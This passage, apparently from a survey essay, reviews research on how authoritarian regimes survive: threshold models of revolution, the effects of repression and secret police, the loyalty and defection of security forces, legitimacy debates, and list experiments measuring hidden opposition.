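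No one can use the model to predict when a regime will fall. Thresholds are private, and people may not know their own. A survey would have to measure them almost perfectly, because in a group of ten, a 10-point change in one person's threshold can make the difference between a lone protester and a revolution. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, writes, "One spark sputters; an identical spark starts a prairie fire." Kuran (1995) accepts this limit in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, arguing that hidden preferences will keep producing surprises and that a theory which accurately predicted the timing of future revolutions would prove him wrong.

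That is a fair test of whether revolutions can be predicted, but the cascade itself remains hard to test. Macy and Evtushenko list revolutions, booing by audiences, failed share offerings and the rise in autism diagnoses among the events that researchers have explained with threshold models or related ones. Because these models can be fitted to so many events afterwards, fitting one more adds little support for them. Kuran recognises that evidence gathered after a revolution is also suspect, because people who had been content with the old government now have good reason to say they always hated it.

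Kuran also concludes that revolutionaries who have just watched a government's support vanish fear that the same could happen to them, so they repress opponents early, including people who fought beside them. He further concludes that if parents hide their objections for long enough, their children may grow up without hearing any. *Private Truths, Public Lies*, his 1995 book, suggests that such children may sincerely support the existing order because they cannot easily imagine another. If so, repression could eventually replace feigned support with sincere support. Kuran thinks this is more likely in closed societies, and least likely where people can judge from personal experience, such as when shops are empty.

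### Whether repression keeps rulers in power

Repression's benefit to a ruler is difficult to measure because rulers repress more when they feel threatened. A simple comparison might find that harsh dictators fall more often, even if repression kept each of them in power longer. *Repression, political threats, and survival under autocracy* (Escribà-Folch 2013) therefore estimated both how danger affects repression and how repression affects survival. The conference version of the article used Freedom House's civil liberties ratings and two standard scores of political terror, which cover abuses such as killings, torture and political imprisonment.

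Escribà-Folch finds that terror and restrictions on civil liberties both help dictators survive, but in different ways. Terror reduced only the risk that a ruler would leave office by regular, nonviolent means. Restrictions, such as bans on meetings, reduced that risk and also the risk of violent or irregular removal. Escribà-Folch's explanation is that terror works against organised groups, whereas restrictions prevent people from acting together. The result is consistent with the threshold model, in which a government is safest when people cannot find out how many others agree with them.

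Other studies disagree about whether physical repression helps leaders survive. Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood (2021), in *Tenure through Tyranny*, review a 2010 study in which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that it had no significant effect. Davenport and colleagues think such results may conflict because the effect of repression depends on how it compares with the challenge. People draw different conclusions about a government that shoots at a small march over bread prices than about one that shoots at an armed crowd outside the palace.

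A study of 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006 compared each government's repression, month by month, with an estimate of how much a government would normally use against the same amount of dissent. Leaders who repressed much less than expected were more likely to lose power in a coup, and those who repressed far more were more likely to lose it in a revolution. The study's interpretation is that officers see a weak response as a sign that the leader can no longer keep order, while excessive violence drives neutral citizens to join the opposition.

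A ruler would find this hard to use as advice, since during a crisis nobody knows what the normal amount of repression is. The 69 states must also include many democracies, so the balance may differ in dictatorships. But the study suggests why a simple average could show no effect. Extra repression may reduce one danger and increase the other, and these effects can cancel out.

The best evidence on preventing protest concerns secret police. Choulis and colleagues recorded which of 111 non-democratic countries had such a force in each year from 1962 to 2010, a total of 3,251 country-years. They compared each country mainly with itself at other times, which rules out permanent differences of history or culture as explanations. Protest was 0.27 lower on their scale when a secret police force existed, a larger difference than the fall in protest in South Africa after its first multiparty elections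 in 1994. The estimate is less precise when they compare only years within the same regime, because few regimes create or abolish a secret police force. The data also record only whether a force existed, not its size or skill.

Surveillance and arrests sometimes provoke the protests they are meant to prevent. Choulis and colleagues cite Christoph Steinert and Christoph Dworschak's finding that political imprisonment led to more protest in East Germany. Surveillance seemed to have the same effect in communist Poland. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests*, found that communities with more secret police officers had more protests but less sabotage.

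The government may simply have sent more officers to rebellious towns. To account for this possibility, Hager and Krakowski used the presence of Catholic priests whom the regime had corrupted in the 1950s. According to Broadstreet's *Does Surveillance Work*, these priests helped recruit secret police agents, and which communities had one was more or less random. If so, differences in surveillance caused by the priests cannot be a response to later protests.

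In 2024 Hager and Krakowski published a correction because they had left the control variables out of part of the calculation. With these included, the estimated effect on protest fell by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect on sabotage grew by about a third. They note that the corrected estimate rests on few observations and that they have other evidence for the link with protest. Still, the Polish evidence that surveillance prevents secret acts by individuals is now much stronger than the evidence that it causes public ones. The method also assumes that a corrupted priest affected protest only through the police, which is doubtful in a country where the Church sheltered much of the opposition.

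*Repression Works* (Zhukov 2022) argues that government violence increases opposition activity at low and moderate levels but reduces it when the violence is extreme enough to stop rebels recruiting. The evidence comes from Chechnya and from local patterns of conflict in 71 countries, and the threshold differs between conflicts. These are armed conflicts, so the finding may not apply to peaceful protests. If it does, a government that starts with moderate violence and escalates could increase opposition before it reaches the level that suppresses it, and it would not know that level in advance.

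Repression also discourages a government's supporters from acting. Slantchev and Matush model a government that makes all political action riskier. Its supporters already have what they want and tend to assume that things will stay as they are, so they have less reason to take risks than opponents who will lose unless they act. In their model, more repression always makes supporters more likely to stay home, but under some conditions it emboldens opponents. A dictator who has spent years discouraging people from taking part in politics may therefore find that nobody comes out to defend him.

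### What fear hides from the ruler

Fear also keeps a ruler from knowing what his people think of him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe points out in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) that a ruler can command worship but cannot tell whether it is sincere. The emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing, was delighted when Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it. The more powerful a ruler is, the less he can trust what people tell him, so Wintrobe concludes that he has more reason to be afraid.

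In December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu condemned unrest in Timişoara from a balcony in Bucharest, and the crowd that party officials had assembled jeered him. Film shows his shock, and within four days he was dead. His 450,000 informers had evidently not given him a usable picture of public opinion.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to introduce a model of when the problem arises. In the model, a popular ruler always hears cheers. An unpopular one may hear them too, and this is more likely in more repressive regimes. The ruler then decides whether to call out his security forces, which is expensive but always prevents a revolt. It costs repressive regimes less because their forces are already trained and on the payroll. If he doesn't call them out and the opposition rebels, he falls only if he is unpopular.

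In a hypothetical example, everyone initially thinks the ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, and the opposition rebels if it thinks he is more than 40 per cent likely to be unpopular.

| | Mild repression | Moderate repression | Severe repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unpopular ruler hears cheers | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that a ruler who hears cheers is popular | 77% | 53% | 43% |
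| Share of the value of power left after paying for mobilisation | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Opposition's response to cheers if the forces stay in barracks | No revolt | Revolt | Revolt |
| Ruler's best choice after hearing cheers | Stay in barracks | Stay in barracks | Mobilise |
| Overall chance that the ruler falls | 0% | 36% | 0% |

If the crowd jeers, the ruler in any of these regimes knows he has to mobilise his forces. If it cheers under mild repression, the opposition believes the cheers and stays quiet. Under severe repression, nobody believes them, so the ruler calls out his forces whether or not he needs them. Only the moderately repressive ruler is in danger. Mobilising would leave him with 40 per cent of the value of power, so after hearing cheers he does better to accept a 53 per cent chance of keeping all of it. He falls if he is unpopular and the crowd cheers anyway, which has a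 36 per cent chance of happening (60 per cent of 60 per cent).

Wintrobe's conclusion therefore holds only for some levels of repression. More repression makes this ruler less safe up to a point and then safer again, though at a continual cost. Gehlbach and colleagues add that rulers can reduce the problem by holding elections with some real competition. A victory persuades the opposition that the ruler may be popular, even though some victories are the result of fraud. Under some conditions, a ruler who can manage information this way will build a more repressive regime than he would without elections.

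The model's least realistic assumption is that soldiers and police always obey. Ceauşescu's forces had fired on crowds in Timişoara before he went out onto the balcony, so he had not simply failed to use them. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes the army, and to a lesser degree the Securitate, as repressing the uprising reluctantly until they realised the regime could not survive. Better information about public opinion would have been of limited use to Ceauşescu without forces willing to act on it.

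### Why rulers cannot fully control their enforcers

A ruler cannot follow suspects, guard prisons or disperse a crowd alone, so he has to delegate violence to people with their own interests. They know more than he does about what is happening in the streets and how hard they are working, so an officer can invent reports from informers, arrest harmless people to fill a quota, or arrive late at a demonstration. The ruler also has to pay them, which creates a problem that Gehlbach and colleagues describe and other scholars call the punisher's dilemma. Enforcers want more pay when the danger to the ruler is greater, and they may become so expensive that his threat to use force is no longer believable.

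Soldiers can also ask for power. Svolik argues that a ruler who faces scattered opponents can manage with police, but one who faces a large, organised opposition needs the army. This is the guardianship dilemma with the population as the enemy. Svolik expects soldiers to intervene openly in politics most often when the threat from the population is moderate. If the threat is small, the ruler has little need of them, and if it is very large, he gives them what they want without a fight. When it is moderate, the ruler and the army test how far they can push each other, and sometimes misjudge it.

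Svolik tested this idea using income inequality as a proxy for the threat a ruler faces from the population, and found that military intervention was most likely at middling levels of inequality. That fits the theory, although inequality is a very indirect measure of how many people are ready to revolt.

Secret police present a similar problem. In *Preventive Repression* (2019), Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski distinguish two ways security agents can enrich themselves. They can use their influence to take a share of the ruler's own benefits, or they can turn to corruption that takes nothing directly from the ruler, such as extorting money from shopkeepers. In their model, both the ruler and the agents do better when such corruption is impossible, and the ruler is more likely to survive. A plausible reason is that agents who live off the ruler's power have more to lose if he falls, while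 extortion leaves them less time to watch the opposition.

The organisation of the police affects both their loyalty and their competence. Sheena Greitens compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016). A ruler who mainly fears a coup divides the security services into rival agencies and recruits from a narrow group he trusts. A ruler who mainly fears the population does better with a unified service that recruits widely, because its officers share information and can move easily among the people they watch. Greitens finds that divided and socially exclusive services use more violence, since they know less about whom to arrest and have fewer ties to the victims. In Taiwan, violence declined after Chiang Kai-shek's government unified its security agencies in the 1950s. The comparison covers only a few countries, but it follows each over time,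 which makes it more convincing than a comparison at a single point in time.

Rulers can also recruit people with few other prospects. Choulis and colleagues cite Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel's research on Argentina, where secret police agents were often mediocre officers with little chance of promotion in the regular forces. Such men may work hard for the regime without believing in it. Career incentives can also matter within an agency. Thomson, in *Bureaucratic Politics of Authoritarian Repression*, finds that surveillance capacity in communist Poland changed when an administrative reform duplicated security headquarters and so created more senior posts.

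Complicity in a ruler's crimes can keep soldiers and police loyal more effectively than pay. Suppose an officer values his job at 10 units and would lose 40 if punished, either by the present government for refusing an order to shoot or by a new government for obeying it. If he has a clean record, he should obey only if he thinks the present government has at least a 44 per cent chance of surviving. If he has already tortured prisoners and expects a new government to punish him whatever he does now, he should obey even if the present government is very likely to fall. A ruler therefore has a reason to involve his officers in crimes early, and the opposition has a reason to offer amnesty to those who refuse orders from now on.

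### When soldiers refuse to shoot

Different forces facing the same crowd may behave differently. Human Rights Watch's *Top Human Rights Tweets of the Week* (2019) describes the protests in Sudan that April, when national security officers, police and auxiliary forces used live ammunition, tear gas and stun grenades. Soldiers tried to protect the protesters and guarded the entrance to their sit-in. Generals removed President Omar al-Bashir within a week of the sit-in's start but kept power for themselves. In June, security forces killed more than a hundred people while clearing the site.

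The most influential figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They report that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They think nonviolent campaigns do better largely because more people can take part in them. Large crowds are more likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours, and soldiers who are not under attack have less reason to stay united behind the government.

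Chenoweth and Stephan also report that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times as likely to succeed when security forces defected. The figure must refer to odds, because more than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded. For example, a rise in the chance of success from 20 to 92 per cent multiplies the odds by 46. Even so, the figure almost certainly exaggerates how much defection causes success. Soldiers often desert a government because they think it is about to fall, as they seem to have done in Romania. Some of those governments would have fallen a few days later anyway.

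Other critics question the list of campaigns. Governments may have crushed some nonviolent movements before they became large enough for historians to notice, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it was. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the list leaves out relevant campaigns, and that many of those labeled nonviolent included riots or other unarmed violence. If so, the comparison is better evidence for the advantage of numbers over guns than for the value of peaceful discipline.

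Revolts have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, and 8 per cent of violent ones. Governments may have learned how to keep their forces loyal, and digital surveillance may have helped them. Recent movements have also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, which are harder to disperse.

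Eva Bellin compared the uprisings of 2011 in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012) to explain why some armies fired on protesters and others did not. The armies of Tunisia and Egypt had career structures and interests separate from those of the presidents' families, and their commanders let the presidents fall. In Syria and Bahrain, commanders shared a religious identity with the ruler that set them apart from most of the population, and they expected to lose everything if he fell. The forces of Libya and Yemen split, and many of the units under the rulers' relatives stayed loyal.

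Bellin adds that the size and character of the crowd matter, because shooting thousands of peaceful people can damage an army's discipline and its standing in the country. But numbers alone may not be enough. Chenoweth estimates that more than 6 per cent of Bahrain's population took part at the peak of the uprising there, an unusually large share, yet the government survived with help from Saudi troops.

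Six countries are too few to separate the effects of ethnicity, family ties, crowd size and foreign help. Bellin's distinction can also be hard to apply before an uprising. Egypt's officers had extensive business privileges under Mubarak, which might have seemed a reason to defend him. It was obvious only afterwards that they expected to keep those privileges without him.

Later researchers use more cases and divide defection into several kinds. Aurel Croissant, David Kuehn and Tanja Eschenauer (2018) list 40 occasions between 1946 and 2014 when large nonviolent protests forced a dictator to rely on the army. They distinguish armies that repress the protest from those that withdraw support from the ruler and those that stage a coup. These distinctions help describe cases like Sudan, where soldiers abandoned the president but not military rule. Holger Albrecht and Dorothy Ohl (2016) treat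 commanders and ordinary soldiers separately. A general can take a whole army over to the other side, while a private usually has to desert alone, so a regime may survive thousands of desertions.

Syria illustrates both this distinction and the limits of loyalty based on identity. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted after 2011, but most units and senior commanders stayed with Bashar al-Assad and fought for years, with help from Russia and Iran. In late 2024 the same army collapsed within two weeks when rebels advanced on Damascus. By then its soldiers were badly paid and exhausted, and Assad's foreign allies were busy elsewhere. A classification of the army made in 2011 would have predicted its behaviour early in the war but not its collapse in 2024.

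A ruler can suppress a revolt even if some units disobey. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership removed him and brought in units from several parts of the country, which shot their way to Tiananmen Square on the night of 3 June. In Leipzig that October, the local authorities had thousands of police and soldiers ready and expected bloodshed. No clear order came from Berlin, and they let the march go ahead. The East German leadership was divided and could not count on Soviet help. China's leaders had also been divided, but Deng Xiaoping had settled the argument before the troops moved.

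## Whether belief in the right to rule prolongs a regime's life

Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989, but other commanders obeyed their orders. They may have thought that the Communist Party had a right to command them, or they may have feared punishment or expected the party to win. These motives look the same from outside, and scholars disagree about whether belief in a right to rule helps a regime survive beyond what fear and the expectation of victory already do.

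According to the usual argument, belief in a ruler's right to give orders prolongs a regime's life because people who hold it obey with less supervision. The ruler can therefore spend less on police and informers, and use less of the violence that makes enemies. With fewer enemies and more money for generals and officials, the regime is less likely to fall. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and watching and deterring one unwilling person costs 100 dollars a year. If 80 per cent are unwilling, obedience costs 800 million dollars a year. If only 20 per cent are, it costs 200 million, and the ruler could use the difference to pay 10,000 officers and officials an extra 60,000 dollars each.

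Popular belief in a regime's right to rule may not greatly reduce its need for repression. The police mainly need to watch people who might organise others. If there are 5,000 of these, winning over several million passive citizens saves little police work. Regimes with many believers have also been very violent. Przeworski (2022) notes in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* that masses of people supported Stalin's purges in the 1930s, the Cultural Revolution in China and the antisemitic campaign of 1968 in Poland. Belief may make such violence cheaper, because neighbours denounce each other without pay, but doesn't necessarily make it rarer.

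The third step is also limited because popular belief directly protects a regime only from the public. By Svolik's count, uprisings and public pressure removed about a fifth of the dictators who lost power against their will. The share must be higher for regimes, since uprisings are more likely than coups to end the regime. If the public brought down half of the regimes that fell, belief strong enough to prevent all of these falls would cut the average failure rate from 4.9 to about 2.5 per cent a year and raise the median life of a regime from 14 years to 28. If the share were only a fifth, the median would rise to about 17 years. These figures exclude any effect of public opinion on officers considering a coup.

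### Evidence that believers obey

The political scientist Margaret Levi studied how rulers collect taxes and called much of the compliance she found quasi-voluntary. People are willing to pay if the government keeps its side of the bargain and others pay too, and the threat of punishment assures them that others will. Suppose that out of a hundred taxpayers, 30 always pay, 60 pay only while at least 95 of the hundred do, and 10 pay only under threat. If the government punishes evasion by the last ten, everyone pays. If it doesn't, those ten stop paying, which leaves 90, so the 60 stop too and only 30 still pay. Coercing a few people can thus sustain willing obedience by many others, so a ruler can't simply replace one with the other.

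Levi and Audrey Sacks examined part of this theory in African countries. According to GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, they compared how effective, competent and fair people thought their government was with how willing they said they were to comply. They argued that where the two are linked, better government can make people more willing to pay taxes, and the revenue can fund further improvements in government.

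The best-known work on obedience to the police and courts is the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after he accounted for how likely they thought punishment was. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether the police and judges had treated them fairly, and less on whether they had got what they wanted.

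Both bodies of evidence rely on what people say they do or would do. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed research on Tyler's theory in 2017 and found little proof that fairer treatment by the police causes people to obey the law more. The theory may also work differently in countries where the police have a history of abuse. In Ghana, a democracy, Justice Tankebe found that people's willingness to cooperate with the police depended much more on how effective they thought the police were than on fairness.

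Levi and Tyler explain ordinary obedience well, but a regime's survival depends more on what people do in the few weeks when it might fall. In a dictatorship, a judge may be scrupulously fair about a parking fine but usually cannot rule against the dictator. Przeworski points out that dictatorships collect rubbish, regulate traffic and issue dog licences like any other government, so someone who stops at a red light in Minsk or Havana isn't expressing an opinion about who should rule.

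### Przeworski's objection

Adam Przeworski argued in the 1980s that private belief has little to do with whether a regime survives. A citizen who stops believing in the government can achieve nothing alone, and has good reason to keep obeying until some organisation offers a realistic alternative. Gerschewski, in *Legitimacy in Autocracies*, quotes Przeworski's remark that "isolated individuals do not shake political orders." A regime can therefore survive with hardly any believers as long as nobody has organised an alternative, and people may desert a government they had been content with when an alternative seems likely to win.

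The Polish independent trade union Solidarity gained about ten million members within a year or so of its founding in 1980. The communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, jailed the union's leaders and later banned it. It stayed in power for more than seven years after declaring martial law. The crackdown is unlikely to have given many Poles more faith in the government, but it broke up the organisation through which they might have replaced their rulers.

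Przeworski's objection also exposes a circular argument common in histories of fallen regimes. Writers attribute a government's fall to its loss of legitimacy, but their main evidence for that loss is the fall itself. The same explanation could be given for any fallen government, so it doesn't show why a particular one fell. Marquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, goes further and argues that "legitimacy" covers such different reasons for obedience that social scientists would do better to study those reasons directly.

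Przeworski's objection is less damaging if belief affects whether an alternative can form. An organiser can more easily recruit people who think the government has no right to rule, and is more likely to be denounced by people who think it has. However, good police work also prevents alternatives from forming, so the absence of an opposition doesn't show whether belief or policing is responsible. Przeworski allowed that a loss of legitimacy matters once it becomes visible. When members of the ruling group see mass unrest, they realise that one of them is likely to break ranks, and then none of them wants to be the last to do so.

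He has also changed his mind about how much support dictators have. In 2006 he and Jennifer Gandhi wrote that dictators are dictators because they cannot win elections. In 2022 he withdrew this and wrote that some dictatorships must have had widespread support for at least part of their history. But he still doubts that researchers can measure this support well.

His original argument works best for ordinary citizens, who are numerous and mostly strangers to each other. Generals, ministers and police chiefs are few, know one another and already command organisations. A garrison commander who stops believing in the regime, for example, has troops under his command. This suggests a narrower claim, close to Weber's, that legitimacy prolongs a regime's life through the beliefs of its elite and staff. Kurt Weyland makes a similar point in a review of Gerschewski's book *The Two Logics of Autocratic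 Rule*, asking whether a dictatorship could be stable if only its staff supported it and they used force to control everyone else.

### Monarchies and communist regimes

Kailitz and Stockemer test the narrower claim most directly in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types* (2017). They expect a dictatorship to last if the way it justifies its power also marks out a small elite whose position depends on the regime. A Saudi prince owes his rank to his birth, and a republic would be unlikely to honour it. A communist official owes his post to years of proven service to the party and its doctrine, and hopes to pass his advantages on to his children. A minister in a personalist dictatorship has no such claim to his position. The dictator can dismiss him at any time, and the minister may do just as well under the next dictator.

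One explanation for the short lives of military regimes is that their claim to rule is temporary. Officers usually justify a takeover as a response to an emergency and promise to leave when it is over. On this view, some juntas didn't fail, because they gave up power as they had promised.

Kailitz and Stockemer classified dictatorships between 1946 and 2009 into six types and estimated each type's chance of breaking down in a given year. They controlled for income, growth, natural resources, ethnic divisions and the decade. The middle column below applies to a typical country in the 1990s that did not depend on natural resources. The last column comes from a second analysis, which also controls for repression and co-optation. They measured co-optation by whether the country had a legislature and whether that legislature was elected.

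| Type of regime | Average duration | Annual chance of breakdown | The same, controlling for co-optation and repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | 21.6 years | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Communist | 20.3 years | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Personalist | 12.5 years | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Dictatorship with multi-party elections | 11.1 years | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Other one-party | 8.4 years | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Military | 8.4 years | 26.7% | 4.1% |

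The average durations are useful for ranking the types of regime but not for estimating lifespans, because they are averaged over country-years, so a regime that lasted forty years counts many more times than one that lasted two. The annual chances are easier to interpret. If they stayed constant, a communist regime would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting twenty years, and a non-communist one-party regime about 5 per cent.

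Both types of regime have a ruling party, so if a party were enough to hold an elite together, they should be about equally durable. Kailitz and Stockemer conclude that what a party stands for matters more than whether the regime has one. They reject Geddes's explanation that ruling parties last because every faction is better off in office.

But communist regimes differed from other one-party regimes in more than doctrine. Kailitz and Stockemer count a regime as communist only if the party controls the economy and society. A government that owns every factory and assigns every flat can punish its opponents without imprisoning them, and its officials can't easily leave for a private company. Several communist regimes also had the Soviet army behind them. Any of these differences might explain some of the gap between 4.9 and 13.6 per cent.

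In Kailitz and Stockemer's second analysis, which controls for co-optation and repression, personalist regimes look almost as durable as communist ones, and military regimes look more durable than one-party regimes. Neither result fits the theory well. The repression data begin only in the 1970s, so this analysis covers 2,197 country-years, compared with 3,931 in the first. It also compares juntas with one-party regimes that have the same kind of legislature. Since juntas seldom allow an elected legislature, this comparison relies on a few unusual cases.

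Even the effect of co-optation is uncertain. Kailitz and Stockemer write that co-optation makes regimes less durable, but their reported figures have the opposite sign. Taken at face value, the figures imply that each step, from no legislature to an appointed one and from an appointed to an elected one, more than halves the odds of breakdown. That would agree with Boix and Svolik's finding that legislatures protect dictators.

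Kailitz and Stockemer say they did not test whether anyone believed these justifications. Belief hardly matters in their theory, because officials who have become cynical about communism may still defend it to keep their posts, and party members who don't believe in it still behave in public as if they did. Their results are therefore better evidence that an elite defends a regime when it has a lot to lose than that it does so out of conviction.

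### Tests of the three supports together

Hans Lueders and Aurel Croissant tested legitimation alongside repression and co-optation, the other two supports in Gerschewski's scheme. They studied dictatorships that held multi-party elections between 1990 and 2009, and asked whether the three supports explained which incumbents lost. They found that the supports explained little, particularly where the opposition had a real chance of winning.

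Steffen Kailitz and Dag Tanneberg replied that a lost election ends a long chain of events. A dictator with secure support doesn't hold an election he might lose, so a sample of contested elections consists mostly of dictators who are already weak. Losing an election also doesn't necessarily end a regime. When the reformer Mohammad Khatami won Iran's presidency in 1997, the data recorded a defeat for the incumbents, but the Islamic Republic survived.

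In most of their calculations, Lueders and Croissant used protest as a sign of weak legitimation. Gerschewski (2017), in *Die drei Säulen und das Überleben elektoraler Autokratien*, objects that protest also becomes possible when repression eases, so the measure mixes legitimation with repression. The absence of protest doesn't show that people accept the government's claims. Measuring legitimation this way counts a regime as legitimate until protest breaks out, which repeats the circular argument in quantitative form.

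Carsten Schneider and Seraphine Maerz reanalysed the same data to see whether the supports work only in combination. Ordinary statistics can miss this. For example, an official ideology might raise a regime's chance of survival by ten percentage points when repression is harsh and lower it by ten when repression is mild. If half of all regimes are harsh, the average effect of ideology is zero, although it matters in every case. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts cases by their combination of conditions and looks for combinations that nearly always occur with the same outcome.

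The study found that no single support mattered by itself, but that two combinations, which it called rigid and adaptive authoritarianism, were associated with incumbents staying in office. No combination explained why other incumbents lost. The positive finding is less impressive than it sounds, because the study kept the earlier measures, and what it counted as ideological legitimation was largely the absence of protest. It isn't surprising that dictators who faced little protest tended to win their elections.

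Gerschewski tests a similar idea in his 2023 book, using the two forms of stable dictatorship he had proposed earlier. Over-politicising rule combines ideology with harsh repression, and he calls it that because the government turns private matters into public ones and divides the country into friends and enemies. De-politicising rule relies on prosperity and quieter repression. North Korea is his main example of the first and Singapore of the second, while Taiwan moved gradually from ideology to performance.

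He applied the same kind of analysis to 45 regimes in East and Southeast Asia since 1945. Most of the stable ones fitted one of the two patterns. One of his clearest results, which he had expected, is that regimes relying on performance are stable only if they avoid large-scale violence. The result also suggests that popular support reduces the need for repression in one kind of dictatorship but accompanies more repression in the other.

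Weyland points out that Gerschewski's combinations account for only about 70 per cent of the stability in the sample, and that even this figure depends on two additional paths that each apply to a single country. One of these paths rests on naked repression with no legitimation, so if Gerschewski has classified that country correctly, a regime can be stable without legitimation. China since Mao fits neither main pattern, which is awkward for a theory of stability. Gerschewski singles out soft repression, such as surveillance and harassment, as the most important condition across the stable combinations. Both main patterns include some form of legitimation, but his analysis does not show that it contributes more to stability than soft repression does.

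The test also covers only East and Southeast Asia, which have had unusually many communist regimes, so the over-politicising pattern might explain much less in Africa or Latin America.

### Measuring support where people are afraid to answer

All these studies infer legitimacy from the type of regime, from protest or from official claims. Surveys would be more direct, but people may hide their real views when asked, a problem known as preference falsification. Election results are no better as evidence. In 1967 an East German diplomat in North Korea reported that the pencil in a polling booth had not been sharpened, and that an elderly woman who asked what to do with her ballot paper was led to the box and made to drop it in. Przeworski, who lived under communist rule in Poland, thinks that turnouts of 99 per cent showed everyone how tightly the party controlled the country, but not how many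 people supported it.

Researchers also need to decide who counts as a believer. Gerschewski sorts people by what they believe and how they behave. Some oppose the regime but act as if they revered it, as the political scientist Lisa Wedeen found many Syrians doing under Hafez al-Assad. They support the regime without thinking it legitimate. Conformists and careerists are harder to place because they have no strong view and go along with whoever is in power. Gerschewski is inclined to count them as believers. In a country with 20 per cent true believers and 50 per cent conformists, counting the conformists would raise the share of believers from 20 to 70 per cent.

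Researchers can get more honest answers with a list experiment. They divide respondents at random into two groups, give one group three names and the other the same three plus the dictator's, and ask each person only how many of these people they support. If the first group's average is 1.2 and the second's is 2.0, the difference implies that 80 per cent support the dictator. Nobody reveals their opinion of the dictator unless they support everyone on the list or no one.

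For *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015. One list added Vladimir Putin to three earlier leaders, Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin. They estimated his support at about 80 per cent, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. When they repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, the gap was larger in some versions. But they also found that people tend to undercount when a list is longer, which makes anyone added to it look less popular, so they warned against attributing the whole gap to fear.

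The gap between direct and indirect measures of support is much wider in China. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick report in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) that more than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50 and 70 per cent in list experiments. They regard the lower figure as an upper limit, because some people may hide their opposition even in a list experiment. They also estimate that fear of repression keeps about 40 per cent of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

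List experiments are imprecise. With 800 people in each group, the estimate may easily be wrong by nine points in either direction, while a direct question to all 1,600 would have a sampling error of about two points. List experiments can therefore detect a gap as large as China's but not a small decline in support before a crisis. They also measure support for a leader or party. Someone may support Putin because the shops are full, or because they can't imagine who would replace him, without thinking that he has any special right to rule.

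Gerschewski suggests asking people what a good political order would look like, what their government says entitles it to rule, and how far it meets both standards. If the answers agree, he would call the government legitimate. In a closed dictatorship these questions may be too dangerous to ask, so researchers have to rely on fieldwork or on country experts, who can only estimate what people believe. Indirect signs such as paying taxes or volunteering for the army are useful only where people could have refused without much risk.

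Researchers can't use any of these methods on the elite and the security forces, whose beliefs matter most to the narrower claim. They can't survey a random sample of Russian generals, for example, as they can Muscovites. Most of the evidence about what these groups believed comes from memoirs, archives and interviews after the regime has fallen, when former officials have good reason to say they had doubts all along.

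### Prosperity and manipulated information

Dukalskis and Gerschewski, in *What autocracies say (and what citizens hear)*, distinguish four ways dictators try to win support: indoctrination, encouraging passivity, performance, and claims to follow democratic procedures. Performance has become more important as fewer regimes promise a utopia. Przeworski mentions peasants from the Chongqing area of China who now live in well-kept city flats on incomes that have doubled every five years, and who need no persuading that they are better off.

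There is fairly good evidence that visible achievements win support. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared Nazi Germany's plebiscites of November 1933 and August 1934 and found that opposition to Hitler fell more where workers were building the new motorways. Neither vote was free, but the same regime controlled both, so the local differences are informative. Few Germans owned cars, so the roads may have won support as much through propaganda as by improving people's lives.

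Support of this kind lasts only as long as people get what they were promised, so it should make a regime vulnerable in a recession. The statistical evidence for this is only partial. In Kailitz and Stockemer's analysis, growth had no clear effect on survival, whereas doubling a country's income per person reduced the odds of breakdown by about 23 per cent. Higher income may make people content, but it also pays for police and patronage. Geddes, as reported earlier, found that growth had some effect on the survival of military and party regimes and none on that of personalist ones.

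The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman think that many modern dictators can stay in power without relying on terror or good performance. In *Spin Dictators* (2022) they distinguish dictators who rule by fear from those who rule by spin. Spin dictators allow some opposition parties and critical media, keep political killings and imprisonment low, and stay popular by convincing people that they govern well. Guriev and Treisman classify 60 per cent of dictators who came to power in the 1970s as ruling by fear and 13 per cent as ruling by spin. For those who came to power in the 2000s, the figures are under 10 per cent and 53 per cent.

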